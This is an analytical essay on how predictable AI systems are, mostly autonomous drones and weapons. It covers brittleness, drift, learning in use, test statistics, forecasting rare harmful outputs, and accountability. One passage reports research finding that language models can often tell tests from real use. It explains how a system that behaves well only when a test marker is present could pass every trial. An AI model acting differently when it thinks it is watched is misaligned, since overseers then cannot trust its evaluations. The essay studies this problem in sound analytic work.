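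A system can fail this way without being attacked. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the *brittleness* of AI as an often rapid decline in performance outside its training conditions, including under "variations a human would expect to be irrelevant".

This refutes the idea that someone who knows what a network did in one instance of a situation knows what it would do in the next. Input-conditional predictability is still possible, since a predictor who has the exact scan and a copy of the network can run the copy. Operators who have only a description of the situation can still make a weaker claim, for example that the drone turns back at 98 out of 100 heaps of the kind found in this mine. That claim states an accuracy and a range of inputs, as the definition requires,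 and testers can check it.

A network's mistakes sometimes fit descriptions that people can use to predict them. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a small armed drone that attacks an enemy headquarters. Its user knows that it may mistake a mop or a broom for a rifle and a telephone receiver for a pistol. Five to ten civilians usually work in the building, and the user expects the drone to attack between three and five of them. He can make this forecast before launch because he can ask whether there will be cleaners inside. If the drone mistook mops for rifles only under a certain combination of lighting and camera angle, its mistakes would be much harder for him to predict.

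Wood stipulates these numbers. He concludes that chance processes in a weapon do not make it unpredictable "in a fundamental or total way", and that the real question is whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. Answering that question for a learned system requires measuring how often the system fails.

### When the rule changes in use

Any such measurement applies only to the rule the system had when it was measured. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quote a 2017 UNIDIR report on systems that keep learning after deployment: "It is not the same system it was when deployed or verified for deployment."

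They compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons and found that only the French and the Chinese mention learning. They regard the omission as a serious fault, because a system becomes unpredictable when it can change its own *transition rules*, which govern how it moves from one internal state to the next. They take the phrase "inherent unpredictability" from an ICRC statement, which they quote with approval. The ICRC was writing about AI and machine learning in targeting generally, which would include networks that stay fixed after training.

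A system that learns in use can stop behaving as people who knew it earlier expect. Suppose the drone turns back whenever its dust reading is above 40. Each time it turns back and a later survey finds the passage open, it raises this limit by 5. After three such mistakes, the limit is 55. A sergeant who trained with the drone when the limit was 40 will expect it to turn back at a reading of 50, but it will continue. If she knows how the limit changes and has the records of the last three flights, she can work out the new limit and predict correctly.

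So the drone can still be predictable to someone even though it learns in use. The limit has become part of its internal state, and a predictor can allow for it as she does for the battery level. As long as the learning process is determinate, an identical drone with the same history would have the same limit. "Inherent" is therefore too strong if it means that no predictor could do better.

The sergeant will find it much harder to predict the drone's actions if it uses a neural network. One update can alter millions of weights, and what the network learns from a rockfall may change how it responds to a steel door. She cannot work out these changes from the flight log. She would have to put a copy of the network through the same history, which is impossible while the drone is out of contact and still learning. She may also not realize that her knowledge is out of date, because the drone looks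 the same as it did last month.

Engineers can avoid most of this by letting the drone record data in flight but not learn from it. They then train a copy at the base, test it, and install it on the drone only if it passes. This replaces continuous learning with a series of fixed rules, each with its own test record. The drone adapts more slowly, which would defeat the purpose of learning in use if its surroundings changed within a single flight. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the French definition treats learning as necessary because programmers cannot foresee the complex situations that a weapon will meet. Engineers could also let the drone learn in flight within fixed bounds, for example by never allowing the dust limit to rise above 60.

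A system's performance can also decline while its rule stays the same, because the world has changed. If the miners switch from white helmets to yellow ones, a network trained only with white helmets may miss people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list this decline after deployment, called *drift*, among the risks of military AI, and warn that operators may be unable to detect it. Freezing the network's weights prevents it from learning during use, but makes drift worse because the network can no longer adapt to yellow helmets.

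Learning in use also differs from the way a language model picks up information during a conversation. The model's weights normally stay fixed, but it receives each new message together with the earlier ones. Its answers change because its input gets longer, and a predictor who has the whole conversation has the same input as the model.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the engineers freeze the drone's network and test it on 3,000 encounters with people in practice tunnels. The drone stops every time, but they want to know how often it might still fly past someone.

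Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is conventionally the one at which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the drone's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 encounters, about one test programme in twenty would still produce 3,000 successes in a row.

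The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials do not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The engineers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to 1 in a million. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The bound also says nothing about particular kinds of encounter, because it averages over all of them. If one person in twenty was lying down, the 3,000 trials included about 150 such people, and the bound for them is 3/150, or 2 per cent. If only three people in the whole programme were under blankets, the drone might fly past as many as 63 per cent of people under blankets. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the shortcut 3/n does not work for very small n.)

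The trials must also be independent. If the engineers filmed the same 30 volunteers a hundred times each, and the drone's response depends mostly on who the person is, they have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is nearer to one in ten. In the extreme case, feeding a determinate network the same scan 3,000 times provides no more evidence than feeding it once.

Everything so far assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains why this assumption often fails for systems that learn from data. The mathematical guarantees behind such learning depend on each example being drawn independently from one fixed source, like repeated rolls of the same die. Real data seldom fully meets this condition. If the source differs even slightly between training and use, the system often performs poorly. Image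 recognition can fail when a familiar object appears in new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background.

Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions, because the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Ten levels each of dust, light and distance make 1,000 combinations, and three more variables with ten levels each make a million. The 3/n bound avoids this problem because it holds however many variables there are, but only for the mixture of conditions that the testers sampled. If the drone moves to a wetter mine, they need a new set of samples.

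Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a hand-written set of fixed rules may also fail to generalise if it is badly specified. But an engineer can read the rules and may notice that none of them covers water.

Repeatedly testing and adjusting a system in one place can make it perform worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose makers train it on data from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. They may unintentionally fit it to the test site by adjusting it after each round of tests to do better there. It could then fail more often in the tropics, even though its training data included them, while still passing its tests in Europe.

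A language model's actions can also be harder to predict if it can distinguish a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

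This shows that something in the inputs marks many tests as tests, though not that the models acted differently in them. A learned rule can depend on anything in its inputs. If a model behaves well whenever that mark is present, it will pass all 3,000 trials, but they will provide no bound on its behaviour when the mark is absent. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A drone, for example, could learn to stop for people only in tunnels with the fluorescent tape that marks a practice site. Testers can reduce the problem by taking their inputs from real use, or by adding and removing the tape to see whether the drone behaves differently.

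### Forecasting how often a model will fail

People can now often predict how frequently a language model will do something over many runs. They can sometimes predict whether it will succeed at a particular task, but rarely its exact output.

A behaviour's frequency is easiest to forecast when the behaviour is common enough to appear in tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast behaviour that had not yet appeared in tests. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. After 900 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 1 in 300, which would mean 300 failures in 90,000 uses. Jones and colleagues got more information from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing.

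A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes. It may therefore refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A test that records only whether one answer was harmful cannot distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 from one with an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion.

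Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow regularly as the number of queries rises. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, so the logarithm falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. A logarithm of 1.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 per cent, so anyone who sent that query a hundred times would probably get the instructions. Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest values in each test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

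They tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, the figure was 72 per cent. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and their forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

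However, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If this average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because many of the probabilities were tiny, even these errors never averaged more than 2 percentage points, but tiny probabilities matter to a developer who plans for billions of queries.

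Most of these tests also measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because this takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

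Rare failures can add up even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 63 per cent. A developer could predict this figure without knowing who will get the harmful answer.

Like the 3/n bound, these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their forecasts are for the worst of many queries that were not adapted to the model's answers. Someone searching for a weakness would choose queries deliberately, like the enemy who works out which points of the scan to darken.

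### Forecasting a single success

A rate over 90,000 cases is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the model will answer one particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that prediction has to work for each new task, because a small variation in a task may lead to a very different outcome. A model's average benchmark score has proved a poor predictor of its performance on individual tasks.

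Another approach is to describe each task by the abilities it demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), this method uses 18 sets of written criteria for abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. The language model GPT-4o rates how much of each ability a task requires, from 0 to 5. An assessor, the kind of forecasting program that *PredictaBoard* uses, can then make its forecasts from these ratings instead of the full text of a new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that such assessors predict well even for types of task and benchmarks they were not built on.

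The ratings work because they replace thousands of tokens with a few numbers that people can understand. This also brings back the gap between situations and inputs, since different inputs can receive the same ratings. A remark about sleeping cats, for example, hardly changes how much mathematics a problem requires. If GPT-4o gives the problem the same ratings with and without the remark, the assessor must forecast the same chance of success for both versions, even though DeepSeek R1 did worse when the remark was included. An assessor can therefore be right on average across tasks with the same ratings and still miss what causes a system to fail at one of them.

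A model's consistency also limits how accurately any assessor can predict its individual answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60 per cent of runs, at random. An assessor who knows this can forecast the rate exactly, but her best guess about whether the next answer will be right will still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, an assessor who knows this can predict every failure.

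Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of language models is of each kind. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times, unless the experiment called for another number, and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that is right on 60 per cent of runs has an average of 0.6. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and its total error is their sum, 0.40. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's *error-incoherence*, which here is 0.24/0.40, or 60 per cent. The share is zero for a model that is always wrong in the same way.

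Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Each model's errors became less consistent as it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly less consistent, but about as accurate.

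Increasing model size did not reliably make errors more consistent. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the larger ones made fewer errors. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

High error-incoherence means that a failure, when it comes, is hard to foresee, but it doesn't mean that failures are common. In the simple case above, a model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent correct ends with a total error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance. Its error-incoherence has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, although it is now much easier to predict whether it will succeed. Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves, because its answers to some questions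 may stop varying, leaving only consistent errors.

Some of the scatter may come from differences in the input rather than from chance. For the science and general knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues put a different random selection of worked examples before the question on each run, and someone who saw the exact text might be able to predict any variation this caused. Their measure counts all these inputs as one question, much as the operators treat all heaps of rubble as one situation.

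When the scatter is random, averaging over many runs reduces it. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Taking a majority vote also makes a model's answers easier to predict, but on a question with two possible answers it makes them more accurate only if the model is right on more than half of its runs. With 101 independent runs, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if the model is right on 60 per cent of runs, and wrong about 98 per cent of the time if it is right on only 40 per cent.

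Voting is also of limited use for machines that act. The drone's computer can evaluate the same scan 101 times and take the majority answer before the drone turns, but the drone cannot repeatedly enter a collapsing passage to compare the outcomes. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, which people often cannot undo. They also warn that their method does not cover open-ended tasks well because it requires a known right answer. They did not investigate why longer reasoning makes errors less consistent.

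### Forecasting the exact output

Language models often give different answers to the same text even when their *temperature* is set to zero, which makes them always pick the token with the highest probability and should make them determinate. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 stated that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other 8 that he was born in New York City.

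The cause was rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may then be different.

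He and his colleagues rewrote parts of the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, although the server ran more slowly. So the variation had not come from chance in the model. Since the other users' requests affected the answer, they were part of the input, although the person asking about Feynman could not see them.

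If the order of addition is fixed, a developer can predict a model's exact answer to a given text by running a copy of the model on it. Most people who rely on a model have to predict its answer without running it, which is much harder. They might hope that the model's own explanations would help.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations let people predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about what the model would do. Chen and colleagues found that models' explanations at the time often failed this test, and that explanations people found convincing were not reliably more likely to pass.

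A model might also forecast its own answers. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt, for example whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. A model trained this way predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second was trained on the same record of that behaviour. The method worked only for simple features of short answers and failed on more complex tasks.

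Later work casts doubt on whether models have this advantage without special training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) examined 21 openly available models. They asked each model about grammar and which word would come next, and compared its replies with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

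The dependable way to learn a model's exact output in advance is therefore still to run the model on the exact input. A company can do this for a standard letter that it sends every month, but not for a question that a customer has yet to type. Even if the company has tested the same question, the result may no longer apply if the customer adds a sentence about her cat.

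## Which failures of prediction are troubling

Nobody complains that a music player on shuffle is unpredictable. A person's failure to predict what a system will do is troubling only when it gives her a reason to restrict, redesign or refuse the system. Whether it does depends on what could go wrong and what her alternatives are. A drone that sometimes turns back for no apparent reason may be good enough for finding trapped miners if the alternative is sending in more miners. If the drone is for routine surveys, its owner might reasonably return it to the manufacturer.

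Five conditions are plausible candidates for what makes a failure of prediction troubling:

1. The system's possible actions include grave harm.
2. The predictor cannot tell in which situations her predictions will fail.
3. No limit bounds the result.
4. Failures strike many copies of the system at once.
5. Nobody can intervene in time.

All five appear in some form in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), which compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. Scharre treats the five as contributions to risk, which leaves open whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for trouble, or only makes it worse.

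### What the system could do

Scharre uses the term *inherent hazard* for the harm a system could do by performing its task wrongly. A toaster can burn bread, while a self-driving car can kill someone, and the car is more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track.

A failure of prediction is troubling only if the system might cause harm, because otherwise nobody has a reason to restrict it. The harm doesn't have to come from a single grave action. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program had made a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that other trading programs had reacted to it. Other researchers dispute that account and suspect several causes, but nobody attributes the fall to a single disastrous trade.

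The harm can also come from people who act on a system's mistaken reports, so even an unarmed system can get people killed. Holland Michel gave an example in the *Popular Science* article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. A reconnaissance drone using bad or falsified data reports that an area probably contains no civilians. The soldiers who act on the report don't know that it is wrong and may have no time to check.

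The possibility of harm alone does not make a system troubling. A hand grenade can kill everyone in a room, but soldiers know when it will explode and roughly how far the blast will reach.

People should also demand more predictability from machines whose failures would do more harm. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) told the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva that only laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to some degree. He used the common formula that risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. By that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people carries the same risk as killing one person for certain. A failure rate that is tolerable in a machine gun may therefore be intolerable in a ballistic missile.

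Wallach concluded that states must prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. His formula supports this well, because the consequences are so large that almost no probability is small enough to make the risk acceptable. He also wanted a broad prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, with perhaps a few exceptions. The formula supports this less well, since the product of probability and consequences can be small for a gun that defends a ship in an empty sea. He also argued that people can add lethal autonomy to any weapon, so states that permit it in small weapons may later find it in large ones. This concern about what states will build next is reasonable, but it doesn't bear on how predictable the small weapons are.

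### Failures that operators can steer around

The formula also requires a probability, and an average probability can obscure the conditions under which a system fails, which an operator most needs to know. Suppose she has 1,000 missions to fly and two drones to choose from. System A fails in 40 per cent of missions in flooded tunnels and never fails elsewhere. Fifty of the missions are in flooded tunnels, so it fails 20 times. System B fails 5 times, and nobody has found anything those missions have in common.

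System B is more reliable, with a success rate of 99.5 per cent compared with 98 per cent for system A. But if the operator keeps system A out of flooded tunnels, it flies 950 missions without failure. She gives up 50 missions, 30 of which would have succeeded. Cancelling 50 of system B's missions would reduce its expected failures only from 5 to 4.75, because she cannot tell which missions will fail.

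In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood (2024) objects to single reliability scores for a similar reason. A rifle that seldom jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and a marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get better results than a novice. He thinks we should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task when a particular person uses it. For example, System A succeeds 98 per cent of the time for an operator who sends it everywhere, but every time for one who knows about the water.

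Her advantage depends on recognising flooded tunnels before take-off. If she misses a quarter of them, system A will fly 12 or 13 missions in water and fail about five times, which is no better than system B. Sometimes she also can't avoid a flooded tunnel, because the trapped miners are in it. If an enemy learns of the weakness and floods every tunnel, system A will fail 400 times in 1,000. Scharre calls exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour *behavioural hacking*. An enemy can't do this to system B until somebody finds the pattern in its failures.

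So a failure can be troubling even when everyone knows where it will occur. It is also not always troubling to be unable to predict where failures will occur. If each of system B's failures destroys only a cheap drone, its owner can budget for five replacements without knowing which missions will need them.

That owner at least knows the failure rate, but Scharre thinks the operators of complex machines often do not. In his view, complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but people lack confidence about where those conditions end. He therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that such systems are simply "unpredictable".

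He takes his explanation from Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Small faults in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and they spread too quickly for anyone to react if the system is *tightly coupled*. Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have alerted the operators.

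Scharre concludes that such accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time. But whether one happens during a machine's lifetime depends heavily on how much people use it. If a machine fails once in 100,000 uses on average and its owners scrap it after 1,000, they have only a 1 per cent chance of ever seeing a failure.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, which Army investigators considered unacceptable. But the US deployed 60 batteries while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Defense Science Board task force estimated that batteries and friendly aircraft could have encountered each other millions of times. If there were two million encounters, the batteries made a fatal mistake in one in a million. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the second might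 have expected no trouble.

Holland Michel worries most about failures he calls "known unknowns", which he describes as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Operators know that the system will fail, but not how. Popular Science gives two contrasting examples. If testers find that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes warm radiators for a group of people, and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over.

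"Impossible to anticipate" is too strong for the radiators alone, since a tester with a few radiators could have discovered the problem. It is more plausible for the whole set of such mistakes, because nobody can test everything that gives off heat. But operators can limit the damage from a mistake without anticipating it, for example by limiting the weapon's range.

### Limits and interruptions

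Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars. The HARM is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering weapon of the kind the ICRC described, can circle for more than two and a half hours. Suppose both carry the same faulty sensor, which mistakes some civilian transmitters for enemy radars. The Harpy has over thirty times as long to encounter such a transmitter. Either weapon can destroy only one wrong target, because it destroys itself when it attacks. A reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

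The fault is equally unforeseen in all three, but they differ in *damage potential*, Scharre's term for the harm a failing system could do before it stops or someone corrects it. Every machine has some limit, if only its fuel, so the third condition has to mean that no limit keeps the worst result tolerable. A failure is no longer troubling if a limit rules out serious harm, but it may still be troubling if the limit allows such harm. For example, a Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but that target could be an airport's radar tower with people inside.

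Damage potential also depends on how quickly someone can step in. A malfunctioning gun that fires at a new target every ten seconds will attack six targets if its operator needs a minute to notice and stop it. The same operator could limit a gun that fires once an hour to one mistake. An off switch that gives a person real control over a slow machine may therefore give them almost none over a fast one. Scharre says that giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic is "merely the illusion of control".

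Someone who wants to intervene also has to understand what is going wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another that had stuck open. They had plenty of instruments, including about 2,000 alarms, but some were faulty and nobody could tell which.

The Patriot cases show what human intervention can and cannot do. On 24 March 2003, a battery identified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, and the human operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". On 2 April, another operator responded to a false missile warning by setting his battery to "ready". He had forgotten, or did not know, that it was in automatic mode. The battery immediately shot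 down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Both failures were troubling even though people could intervene. Scharre argues that people kept single mistakes from becoming many by halting the batteries once they saw what had happened. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft. Being unable to intervene therefore makes a failure worse, but it isn't enough on its own to make one troubling. Nobody can call back a bullet, for example, and that alone doesn't make a stray bullet a troubling failure of prediction.

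### One fault in a hundred machines

Suppose an army has 100 machines, and each fails on 1 per cent of days. If they fail independently, for example because parts wear out, about one fails each day. If they all fail because of the same software flaw, none fails on 99 days in 100, and all of them fail on the remaining day. An operator who halts one faulty machine that day may still have 99 others in the air.

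| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Days with more than ten failures | fewer than 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

Which fleet is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If the machines protect a city and at least 90 have to be working, the first fleet will practically always do its job, while the second will leave the city undefended on three or four days a year. If each failure costs the army one cheap machine, the two fleets cost the same in the long run. If a single mistaken shot could start a war, the first fleet is far more dangerous, because it would fire at least one on 63 per cent of days.

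A shared flaw makes matters worse when machines failing together do more harm than the same number failing at different times. This is common, because people rely on some machines to cover for others. Having several backup generators is good protection against one of them breaking down, but not against an event that can disable most of them at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators.

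Shared flaws are also harder to find. If testers run all 100 machines for one day, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing a failure when failures are independent, but only a 1 per cent chance when the flaw is shared. Scharre gives a real example from ordinary software. Eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but nobody had tested how the software would handle crossing it.

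When one of several identical machines fails, its operators learn that the rest may fail the same way. If the first F-22 had crossed the International Date Line an hour ahead, the others could have turned back.

### How much risk is too much

Of the five conditions, only the possibility of harm is necessary, and none is enough alone. Avoiding certain missions, limiting the damage and stopping the machine can partly substitute for one another. For example, a crew that has launched a HARM missile at the right radar doesn't need to recall it, because it will be down in a few minutes. A failure of prediction is troubling when serious harm remains too likely after the operators have done what they can with all three remedies.

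To judge whether a failure is "too likely", Taddeo and colleagues recommend adapting a principle from safety engineering called ALARP, under which people must make a risk "as low as reasonably practical". This means reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. If a cheap sensor would halve system B's failures, its makers should fit the sensor even if five failures in 1,000 were already tolerable. Taddeo and colleagues add that the acceptable risk is lower when an AI system supports decisions with a higher impact. They admit that ALARP would not be sufficient alone. ALARP is hard to apply to Holland Michel's known unknowns, because nobody can tell how far a precaution has reduced a risk that nobody can estimate.

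They also worry that even a system with no errors of design or development could produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen when it went into use. Suppose engineers program the rescue drone to hover and signal whenever it finds a living creature. In a mine full of rats, it will follow this instruction perfectly and drain its battery. A tester who checks only whether the drone obeys its instructions will miss this problem.

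A surprising action can be the right one and still do harm. A self-driving car that brakes hard for a child does the right thing, but a driver behind who did not expect it may run into the car. Taddeo and colleagues are therefore right to include correct outcomes in the predictability problem. But an unforeseen correct outcome need not be troubling, as when the drone finds the miners by a route nobody expected.

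### Predictable and still unacceptable

Good prediction does not make a system acceptable. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, which generally lock onto the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. If the field of view contains an enemy radar and an airport radar beside it with a stronger signal, anyone who knows this can predict that the missile will hit the airport.

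The missile meets any reasonable test of input-conditional predictability, but firing it there would be indefensible. Wood says that such missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames the people who negligently use them in places where they don't belong. A correct prediction is useful here because it gives the crew a reason not to fire.

His diagnosis fits a crew that ignored the airport, but less well a crew that checked and found the enemy's radar stronger than the airport's. The enemy could switch his radar off while the missile was in flight, leaving the airport as the strongest source. Like the landmine, the missile would still be perfectly predictable from its inputs, but the crew would have been wrong about what those inputs would be. Whether they were negligent depends on whether they should have expected the enemy to do this.

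### Are soldiers any easier to foresee?

Wood remarked that human soldiers sent into the tunnels would be as hard to forecast as the drone. He also thinks we know what soldiers will do in given situations, but "to a lesser degree" than we know what a determinate computer will do. If armies may responsibly send soldiers whose exact actions nobody can foresee, being unable to foresee a machine's exact actions is not enough to rule the machine out.

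That much is right, but it doesn't show that the machine is as acceptable as the soldier, since other differences between them may matter. One is that people share a psychology. A sergeant who has never met a recruit can guess that he will flinch at an explosion, because she would. She can't predict a neural network's behaviour that way. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in 2015 that image-recognition networks could mistake patterns that looked like static or wavy lines for animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre is troubled less by the mistakes themselves than by how alien they were, since no person would think to guard against them.

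Shared psychology is an imperfect guide to what other people will do, and some of the surprises are welcome. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre notes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have followed its programming. Such a system would have been more predictable than Petrov, but the outcome could have been much worse.

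A second difference is that soldiers can be held accountable. An officer can ask a soldier why he fired, and a court can punish him. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, list gaps in accountability among the concerns about autonomous weapons, and Holland Michel asks how anyone can be held accountable for a failure that no existing test could have revealed. Holding a soldier accountable does not undo the harm he has done. Accountability matters to prediction only because a soldier who expects to answer for his actions has a reason to follow his orders, which makes him somewhat easier to predict. Who should be accountable for a machine's actions is largely a legal question.

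The third difference is that no two soldiers are identical. One soldier may mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers will make the same mistake in the same way. Thousands of drones with the same software might do so. This is the best of the three replies, because it holds even if each drone makes fewer mistakes than each soldier. Soldiers can sometimes fail together too, since those with the same faulty map may all shell the same village, and the Patriot operators shared a habit of trusting their machines. An army could make simultaneous failures less likely by giving its drones several kinds of software, but it would have to test each kind separately.

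Wood answers such worries by arguing that trained and familiar agents can be trustworthy even when nobody can see into their minds. His model is again the army dog, whose handler is responsible for recognising when it may act unpredictably. Wood wants armies to stop thinking of people as "users" of opaque AI systems and to give each system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler, ideally one who has trained with it. He compares the handler's familiarity with the system to the understanding that pilots and tank crews gain from working inside a machine, which he thinks no textbook can supply.

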